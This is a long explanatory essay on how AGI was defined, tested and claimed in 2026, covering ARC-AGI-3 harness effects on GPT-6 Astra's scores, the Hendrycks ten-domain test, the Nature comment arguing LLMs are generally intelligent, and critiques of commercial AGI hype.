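The last column adds up to 5.95 out of a possible 15, or 39.7%. A second cap prevents a game's score from exceeding the weighted share of levels finished, here 10 out of 15, but this system is well below it. The final result is the average over all the games. (The foundation's paper prints the 1.15 inside the square, which would allow a level score of 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.)

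Only actions in the game count toward the score. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system can reason for as long as it likes before each move without penalty. Chollet's definition requires efficiency but doesn't specify a resource, which could be time, computing power, data or risk. The foundation chose actions to stand for all of them, and acknowledges in its paper that this is an "opinionated decision".

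### Why the harness changed the result

At launch, the best commercial model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%, according to the paper's April revision. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. If every game has five levels, a system could score about 0.50% by finishing the easy first level of four games as efficiently as people do and failing everything else. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to the foundation's page on it. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

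The two results differ because of the harness, the software around a model during a test that determines what it can see, remember and do. OpenAI had looked into this in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. The model writes out private reasoning before each action, and the harness deleted this reasoning after each move, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief comments but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that is a little over 40 screens, fewer than the roughly 50 actions needed for the sixth level of one public game.

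OpenAI then ran the same model on the public games, but kept its reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, and the foundation refuses to treat scores on the public games as a measure of progress. But both runs used the same model and games, so the difference is hard to explain except by the two settings.

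ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. To work within this limit, Astra used a dense shorthand of its own, as in the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the colour of a moving part. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives Astra's scores at different reasoning settings, which the tester can choose.

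| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in this harness beats Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. Oddly, no reasoning also beats low reasoning within the Standard harness. A model whose private reasoning is off may do more of its work in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. This is a guess, but it would fit OpenAI's account of what went wrong in July.

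The Standard harness score is better for comparing different companies' models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. The Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking between moves. The adapter's settings aren't specific to these games, since OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT. The adapter only stores the model's reasoning and can't do the reasoning itself, although The Next Web's headline credits the harness with the score. The Next Web has a stronger complaint, which is that the most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, mixes the two harnesses. It admits that it published that comparison too.

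Some harnesses do contain human strategies, which was the foundation's original worry. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0% in another game. Much of the skill in the first game came from the people who wrote the harness and didn't transfer to the second.

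### What a near-perfect score shows

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had assumed that even a successful AI would need to explore more than a person, but the best models now play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

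ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The private games are harder for people too, so even Astra's 62.7% is probably higher than the average tester would score on them.

Astra is less impressive on cost. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. Whether Astra learned the games "as efficiently as a human can" depends on whether efficiency is measured by actions, where Astra used fewer than people, or by cost. Chollet's definition doesn't specify which.

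There is also a dispute about which ability the games test. The foundation designed them to test reasoning, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* is subtitled "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". People see a picture, while the official harness gives a model 4,096 cells as text. If the subtitle is right, early models may have failed partly because they couldn't make out the scene. The foundation denies that perception is the obstacle and cites the 97.1% that Opus 4.6 scored with the Duke harness. That result shows that the model could read one game, but it doesn't rule out a perception problem in the game where the score stayed at zero.

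Outsiders also can't tell from a score whether a developer trained its model on lookalike games, as the foundation suspects happened with the earlier versions. The private games deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but doesn't remove the worry.

ARC Prize hasn't claimed that Astra is AGI, though others have. It said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. The definition covers any skill a human can acquire, including nursing and negotiating a lease, but the test samples only small puzzle games. ARC Prize is already planning harder tests.

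Critics may call this moving the goalposts. It's defensible if the tests are used only to rule AGI out, so that a failure shows an ability is missing and a pass shows only that that ability is present. But the problem with the harness weakens even that defence. In July, Sol's score of 7.8% looked like proof that the model couldn't learn new games, but much of the problem was that the harness kept deleting its reasoning.

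### Ten domains with equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues do claim that a perfect score on their test would be AGI. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century by studying which test scores tend to go together in people. From it they take ten domains and give each a maximum of 10 points. The table shows their scores for two OpenAI models in the current version of the paper. (An earlier version evidently gave GPT-5 a total of 58, the figure that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quotes.)

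| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. The 57% therefore describes a system from a year earlier and doesn't measure how far current systems are from AGI.

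Systems earn points by reaching set thresholds. Two of the reasoning points require 86% on a logic test, about the human level. Another four come from Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles used in many intelligence tests, with two for puzzles in pictures and two for puzzles in words. On each form, a system gets one point if it reaches the human median and two if it reaches the 90th percentile, so a system at the 51st percentile scores the same as one at the 89th.

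To test long-term memory storage, the tester gives the system some information, lets it have the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, and then asks for the information in a new session. The system might have to recall a phone number, the plot of a short story or the name that goes with a face. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. A model can keep a long document available during one session, but Hendrycks and colleagues call relying on this a "capability contortion", which means using one strength to make up for a missing ability. They doubt that it can work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

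Hallucination accounts for four of the ten points for memory retrieval. To get them, a model must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, with internet search turned off. The four points are all or nothing, so OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini would both get zero, although the second made about a third as many errors. If the rate means the share of wrong answers, a model that answered "I don't know" every time would get all four, though it would lose points for knowledge. Some current models may well qualify. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 5% wrong on Artificial Analysis's test, but that test has different questions.

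The weights have drawn the most criticism. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage scores 9 × 10 + 0 = 90%. It could beat most people at mathematics but wouldn't remember its colleagues from one day to the next. A system with 9 out of 10 in every domain would also score 90%, but few employers would think the two equally useful. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that the scoring treats intelligence as a "flat checklist", and asks whether something that can't retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the same 90% case, say that such a system would suffer from a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

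A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would avoid this result by giving the forgetful system 0% and leaving the even one at 90%. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 0% as well, which would hide everything that improved between them. No formula can decide how far a strength should make up for a weakness, because that depends on what someone wants the system for.

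The weights within each domain can look arbitrary. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues defend weighting the domains equally on the grounds that they don't know which should count more. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on other mental tests well, which gives psychologists a reason to value them highly, but the same may not hold for machines.

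That defence is honest, but it exposes a deeper problem with construct validity. An employer can learn something about a job applicant from a short test because people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else, so researchers have to show separately that a machine's test result indicates anything beyond the test. Hendrycks and colleagues cite some evidence that it might, from studies in which many abilities of AI systems rose with the computing power used in training. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

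*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, finds an advantage in borrowing from psychology. Because the list of domains was fixed in advance, nobody can quietly narrow it to suit a favourite system. But the audit also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. And only the domains came from psychology, since Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weights and adapted the tests themselves.

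They also try to stop developers from tailoring systems to the test. Their definition describes tasks instead of relying on a fixed set of questions, so a tester can rephrase questions or write new ones. They accept that two testers may therefore give the same system different scores. The ARC Prize Foundation made nearly the opposite choice. It uses private games and automatic scoring to test every system in the same way, but developers know exactly what kind of game to train their systems on.

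### Whether a test settles the meaning

Heidy Khlaaf complained that AGI is too ill-defined to evaluate rigorously. Her complaint doesn't apply to a claim about a particular test. For example, in March 2026 anyone could have predicted which month a commercial model would match the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, and by September everyone could see whether the prediction was right.

But no test can make people accept it as the meaning of AGI, so each of these definitions also adds to the list of existing ones. The same system could easily meet one definition and fail another. Astra's 99.9% shows that it can learn a new game within one continuous session, but it might still forget the game by the next day and score zero on memory storage. The tests also differ on what counts as the system. Hendrycks and colleagues turn off internet search. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product with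 its built-in tools, although they compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They would let the human sample use the same tools.

These disagreements are better than those about undefined words, because each side can point to the task, weight or tool it objects to. They could also shrink. Early thermometers used different liquids and scales, but they rose and fell together, which gave people a reason to think they all measured the same thing. People could come to trust AGI tests in a similar way if the systems that did well on one also did well on the others, and on ordinary work that nobody had tested. The scores for that comparison don't exist yet. Hendrycks and colleagues have published results for only two models, both older than ARC-AGI-3, and DeepMind still lacks good tests for four of its ten faculties.

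## Claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived

Early in 2026, four professors at the University of California San Diego wrote in the journal *Nature* that current LLMs already have general intelligence. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived. Critics answered each claim within days. The two disputes went very differently because the professors had set out a standard and argued that LLMs meet it, while the executives offered no standard.

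### A standard taken from people

Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher of science, wrote the *Nature* comment with the machine learning theorist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. They define general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", in a passage that Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means strong rather than superficial performance in those domains. They settle what counts as "sufficient" by paradigm cases, examples that everyone already accepts. People are the paradigm case, so a machine has enough breadth and depth if it has as much as an individual person.

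The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes the comment's conclusion, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines already exist. Johnson, who reported on the comment for the university, writes that such a machine doesn't have to work like a brain or surpass people, and that it doesn't have to be perfect or master every task, because no individual person is perfect or masters every task.

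Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which is roughly what a Turing test checks. The middle, or expert, level includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the best LLMs have reached the expert level, and that requiring the highest would be unfair because nearly every human would fail.

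Evidence for the lowest level comes from a March 2025 experiment in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual human. This is an unusual way to pass, because judges who couldn't tell the two apart would have picked the model about half the time. They evidently noticed a difference and misread it, perhaps because they expected a machine to sound stiffer.

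The comment answers several objections by comparing LLMs with people. One objection is that LLMs hallucinate, but people have false memories and biases and still make important contributions. Another is that LLMs have no body, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Industry leaders also demand perfect reliability or instant learning, neither of which we demand of individual people.

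Each of these replies shows that a being can lack one particular thing and still be generally intelligent, but not that a system can lack all of them at once. Hawking had the full use of his body as a child, when he was learning what objects are and how people behave, so his case is weak evidence about a system that has never had a body.

Whether an LLM has a person's breadth also depends on the choice of domains. The professors listed subjects such as mathematics, language and science, and an LLM can show in writing how much it knows about them. If they had listed mental faculties instead, as Google DeepMind's researchers do, they would have included memory, and GPT-5 got no points for storing new memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The paradigm case doesn't show which list to use, because an ordinary person does well enough on both.

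*Turing cycles* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". General intelligence can be a matter of degree, but AGI has become the name of a milestone in forecasts and in OpenAI's charter. LLMs could therefore have a good deal of general intelligence without anyone having reached that milestone.

### Whether good performance is enough

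*Nature* also published a short reply to the comment. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, accuses Chen and his colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI and of confusing good performance with intelligence.

They say that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, and cite Legg and Hutter's formula and later work by Goertzel. On their account, this meaning stayed broadly stable for years, until others weakened it by equating AGI with benchmark scores or economically useful work. But the economic meaning is as old as the term, since Gubrud's definition was already about replacing people at work. Chen and his colleagues also reject the economic meaning. They do require less than some of the pioneers wanted, but the term had no single original meaning.

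The charge about performance rests on the fact that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that this doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning. The experiment is a good reason not to judge from one task. Chen's argument rests on many tasks, though, and success at tasks as different as writing essays and solving olympiad problems would be much harder to dismiss. We also know the limits of pigeons from watching them fail at other tasks. The experiment is therefore a reason to test behaviour more widely, but it gives little reason to look beyond behaviour.

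Legg and Hutter's formula, which they cite as the original standard, takes no account of how an agent works internally. It's hard to hold LLMs to that formula and also insist that behaviour can't be decisive.

Quattrociocchi and others provide better evidence with an experiment that compared how people and LLMs judge the reliability of news sources. People and LLMs often gave the same final rating. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even if the input described the evidence as uncertain. This fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why models guess. Because the difference is in behaviour, a test could also detect it.

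The three critics make a strong argument about benchmarks. They cite medical tests on which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable when the questions were changed slightly. A model that finds the right diagnosis without the facts a doctor would need has probably learned something about the test rather than about medicine. These results count against LLMs even by Chen's standard, because they cast doubt on the models' depth.

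Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, roughly the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is a forecast, and the low figure could as easily reflect slow adoption or high costs as a lack of intelligence in AI.

They also discount the proofs that LLMs had found for some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Citing Terence Tao, they say the models mostly searched and recombined known techniques very fast, and they add that some of the problems had stayed open because few people cared about them. That was a fair reading of those results, but later in the year AI companies announced that they had solved much more famous problems, which had not stayed open for lack of interest.

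### Functionalism and the charge of circularity

Salvaggio objects to the philosophy behind the comment, which he traces to functionalism, the view that having a mind, or intelligence, is a matter of what a system does, not what it is made of. As he describes it, this means a machine that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. But engineers designed LLMs to produce the behaviour that functionalists look for, so he calls it circular "to use the same tests to build and to evaluate the same system".

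His description fits behaviourism, which considers only outward behaviour, better than it fits most versions of functionalism. A program that only looked up replies in an impossibly large table, with a sensible reply for every possible hour-long conversation, would pass an hour-long Turing test. A strict behaviourist would have to call the program intelligent, but a functionalist could refuse, because nothing inside it does what reasoning does in a person. Functionalists therefore have their own reasons to ask how an LLM works. They can accept much of what Quattrociocchi and colleagues say about underlying processes, but they can't accept the objection that a machine lacks intelligence simply because it is a machine.

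The charge of circularity is strongest for conversation. Developers train LLMs on human writing and then adjust them until people like the answers, so it's hardly surprising that people find the answers human. But a test can be good even if people train for it. Flying schools train pilots to land and then test them on landing, and the test works because nobody can pass it without being able to land. It's easy to imagine a system passing a test of small talk without having the ability being tested, but much harder to imagine this for a new olympiad problem, where an examiner can check every step of the proof.

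Salvaggio grants this about programming, where code either runs or doesn't. He accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. His objection is about writing that has to convey something. He asks how well an LLM writing about police brutality could behave as if it had felt a baton in its back. This is a good reason not to use LLMs for some kinds of work, but most of the evidence at Chen's expert level is closer to the programming case.

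No test could settle the rest of Salvaggio's disagreement with the comment. He would describe intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, with an impulse to produce and resolve doubt. By that definition, an exam result can't show that an LLM is intelligent. He also writes that a name is useful only if it helps us see the system clearly, and that he doesn't know what AGI is in the comment "beyond a category choice". Here he and Chen disagree about which name is more misleading.

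### Two executives and a new model

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, introduced Astra to reporters on 3 September. He acknowledged that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He then suggested that people might look back in a couple of years and decide that AGI had been created at about that time, perhaps with Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

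Brockman's guess about how people will look back can at least be checked. But it is a guess about how people will use the word "AGI", and they could come to call Astra AGI because companies kept calling it that.

Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" on X and congratulated OpenAI. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI" (The Next Web, 2026). Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre campus there. Huang did not define AGI in his post, but he mentioned that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to train the model.

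Huang's earlier statements don't supply a definition either, because they differ. HotNews.ro's *Inteligența artificială generală a sosit* reports that in 2023 he described AGI as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence reasonably well, and expected it within five years. In the spring of 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that we had already achieved AGI, apparently meaning an AI that could build a valuable company. On an earnings call shortly before Astra's release, he said that we could claim AGI "for many tasks" but that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point", according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*. If AGI was already here in the spring, it can't have arrived with Astra in September. He may still be right about Astra on some definition, but nobody can tell which one he meant.

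Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", in a post that Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes. He called the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) on 10 September. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Because no test of AGI is generally accepted, the society compared Astra with a series of tests that researchers had proposed.

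Several proposed tests of AGI require much more than a chatbot can show in writing. Steve Wozniak's coffee test and the Robot Student Test require a robot, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test is about doing jobs people are paid to do. Another test, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, puts an agent into a series of automatically generated environments and measures how well it adapts, which brings something like Legg and Hutter's idea closer to a usable test. The AGI Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

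For Turing's Imitation Game, the society's table cites evidence from earlier GPT models rather than from Astra. This is a small gap, because a newer model can presumably hold a conversation at least as well. The entry for the Lovelace Test also relies on earlier models. That test requires a machine to originate something that its designers can't explain by its design. LLMs might pass too easily, because Bergen told the university that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building them. If designers can't explain most of a system's output, they can't explain its originality either, and the test would measure how little they know about the system.

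The table below compares five standards with the evidence about Astra. The first two entries come from the society, and the other three draw on ARC Prize, Marcus's estimate and OpenAI's published results.

| Standard | What it requires | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game | Conversation at a human level | From earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Originating something its designers can't account for | From earlier GPT models |
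| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Completing at least eight | Perhaps one or two |
| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and outperforming humans at most valuable work | 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows |

The best result is on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", in a statement quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age (2026) that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

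OpenAI's charter would be the natural standard for its president to use. Business Standard divides the charter's definition of AGI into breadth and autonomy, and finds clear progress in autonomy. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. But these figures don't compare Astra with human workers, so they can't show that it outperforms them. Progress is also uneven. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below Sol's earlier position on GDPval-AA, a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

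OpenAI also changed some of Astra's published figures around the launch. It changed the reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and back, and an early draft for journalists gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. Two Stanford doctoral researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed the changes to "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests with small adjustments to find the highest score. The ARC-AGI-3 change has a simpler explanation. ARC Prize published both scores, for two different reasoning settings, and OpenAI probably switched to the better one.

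It is also unclear which system the claim is about. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. An unreleased and more capable model had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society points out that Astra can't necessarily do alone what several systems can do together. If combined results counted, a company could claim to have AGI by adding together the best result from each of its models.

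Marcus's view of Astra was more favorable than his answer to Huang suggests. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote on the day of the release that the model looked like a genuine advance. He felt vindicated because it writes out symbolic descriptions of the games it plays, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

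He answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage for a bet. He thought Astra might complete one or two of them, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* (2026). Forrester, a consultancy, accuses him of moving the goalposts because several of the ten look more like tests of superintelligence. It also points out that he helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires AGI to match a well-educated adult.

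Forrester has a point about the difficulty of the list. The AGI Society describes eight successes out of ten as strong evidence for generality, but a system could be general and still score lower. Most people would presumably fail the harder tasks too. A score for Astra on Hendrycks and colleagues' test would be a more useful reply to Huang.

### What the two sides actually disagree about

Some of the people who have thought longest about AGI disagree about whether it has arrived, though they mostly agree about what the machines do. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser separates generality from level of ability. The first LLMs, for instance, were general but barely articulate. On that basis, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says we got AGI when machines began to have language, years before Astra. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system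 wouldn't need to read the entire internet. Goertzel, who uses Astra, finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

Agüera y Arcas could accept that LLMs read far more than people do, and Bach could accept that LLMs can handle an open-ended range of requests. They disagree mostly about whether the term "AGI" should require efficient learning. The disputes over whether AGI needs a body, an inner life or the ability to beat experts are also mostly about the definition, so more testing won't resolve them.

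Marcus's question about robustness can be answered without agreeing on what AGI means. Someone could give Astra a hundred unfamiliar jobs, let it work without help and count how many it finishes acceptably. Chen and Quattrociocchi also disagree about a factual question, which is how well test scores carry over to new situations. Neither side knows enough about this yet, and it matters more to an employer or a regulator than whether a system is called AGI.

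Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, showed in November how a stated definition helps. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, he defined AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He then gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a range of difficult jobs. It turned a small keyboard into a games console on the first try. It also read public agendas from 201 local governments and planned a business that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick stopped that experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business.

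Fable 5.2's research paper had a clever design but ran to 182 pages, because the model added a new analysis for every criticism and never cut anything. It also didn't register its methods publicly in advance, although Mollick had asked it to. He concluded that the model was "almost" AGI. He chose the few tasks himself and compared the results mainly with his experience of students. Readers who disagree with him can still say which task he judged too generously, which nobody could do with Huang's post.

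Later that month, the debate turned to superintelligence. On 20 November, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Two days later, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, without naming a model or giving evidence in the post, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes. Yann LeCun replied that no cars can yet drive themselves everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

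NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes other users who objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars already carry paying customers. LeCun didn't dispute the proof in his reply, and those taxis don't contradict him, since he was talking about cars that can drive without a human in all conditions. Musk and LeCun could agree on what Claude did and what cars can't yet do, and still disagree about whether to call Claude's feat superintelligence.

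## The argument that AGI is promoted for commercial reasons

When Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, he also mentioned how many of his company's chips OpenAI had used to train the model. Some critics think most talk of AGI is similarly commercial, and that companies keep promoting the idea because it brings in money. Naomi Klein made a similar argument in 2023 about the promised benefits of AI. Later critics have tried to explain how the promotion works, and they can also cite a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly attached a dollar figure to AGI.

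### How a vague promise could pay

The critics argue that the promise of AGI attracts investment, makes present costs look small and gives governments a reason not to regulate the industry. Because the promise is vague, nobody can show that it has failed, so it can keep having these effects for years.

In a short article, *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make most of this case. They call AGI a vague label for technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say the label helps executives avoid accountability while collecting billions from investors and the public. They open with Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, who said in January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon". He was speaking at Donald Trump's press conference for Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI data centres.

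Son is a more complicated example because he was investing in AI as well as promoting it. That April, SoftBank led a funding round worth up to $40 billion for OpenAI. He presumably expected a return on that much money, but the investment also gave him a reason to talk up the company afterwards.

OpenAI openly connects AGI with fundraising. When it finished reorganising its business in October 2025, its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (quoted in City AM's *OpenAI eyes $1 trillion IPO as soon as 2026*). On its page about its structure, OpenAI also says it made the change to raise capital and attract the people it needs for its mission.

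But investors were also buying into an existing business. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and that OpenAI took in $2 billion a month. OpenAI's last valuation, $852 billion, was roughly 35 times a year's revenue at that rate, so investors clearly expected enormous growth. They could expect that growth without expecting AGI, since very large sales of chatbots and coding tools might be enough. Anthropic was valued even higher, at $965 billion, and the newspaper attributed its rise to Claude Code, a tool that writes software.

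Hanna and Bender cite Eric Schmidt, who has said that people shouldn't worry about emissions from AI because AGI will solve climate change. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because it is so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other aim.

As a hypothetical example, if new data centres do $10 billion of damage to the climate and have a 2% chance of leading to AGI worth $1 trillion, the expected benefit is $20 billion, twice the damage. If a critic says the chance is only 0.2%, the promoter can get back to $20 billion by saying that AGI would be worth $10 trillion. People are right to reason in much the same way when they buy fire insurance, but insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, and nobody has comparable records for AGI.

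AI Now adds that people who proposed earlier technical fixes for social problems at least had to show how the fixes would work. Schmidt skips this step. Klein had made much the same objection to Schmidt's earlier remarks about AI and the climate.

The evidence about regulation is weaker. AI Now says that the race to AGI gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands", and Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025. They don't show that members voted for it because of AGI, and the Senate later removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. AI Now also complains that fears about AGI have led to aggressive controls on exports to China. Those controls stop companies such as Nvidia from selling their best chips there, so belief in AGI has sometimes brought the industry more regulation.

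### Deep hype and venture capital

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that AGI is promoted through "deep hype", his term for promises of civilisational change set so far ahead that nobody can check them now. Most hype can be checked sooner. If a company promises a wonderful phone, buyers find out whether it is any good once it goes on sale. He also contrasts AGI with narrowly defined technologies such as insulin, whose promoters find it harder to recover from a failure. Insulin fails if it doesn't lower blood sugar, but AGI has no single purpose at which it could fail.

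He thinks that uncertainty keeps deep hype going, and he sorts the uncertainties into two groups:

- Constitutive uncertainties are about AGI itself. People don't know what it is, what they would use it for, when it will arrive or how anyone would make money from it.
- Consequential uncertainties are about its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between countries, human survival and ethics.

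His best example is Sam Altman's statement in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is early 2030, and five thousand is the middle of 2038. The phrase makes superintelligence sound close, but it may be nearly fourteen years before anyone can hold Altman to it.

Belsunces Gonçalves also says that something so uncertain can attract money because of venture capital, the business of investing in young companies that may grow very fast. A fund could put $1 million into each of twenty companies, lose everything on nineteen, get $50 million back from the last, and still more than double its money. Such an investor has little use for a founder who promises modest, reliable profits, and Belsunces Gonçalves says that venture capitalists openly encourage founders to promise too much. He notes that Altman spent more than half of his career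 in venture capital.

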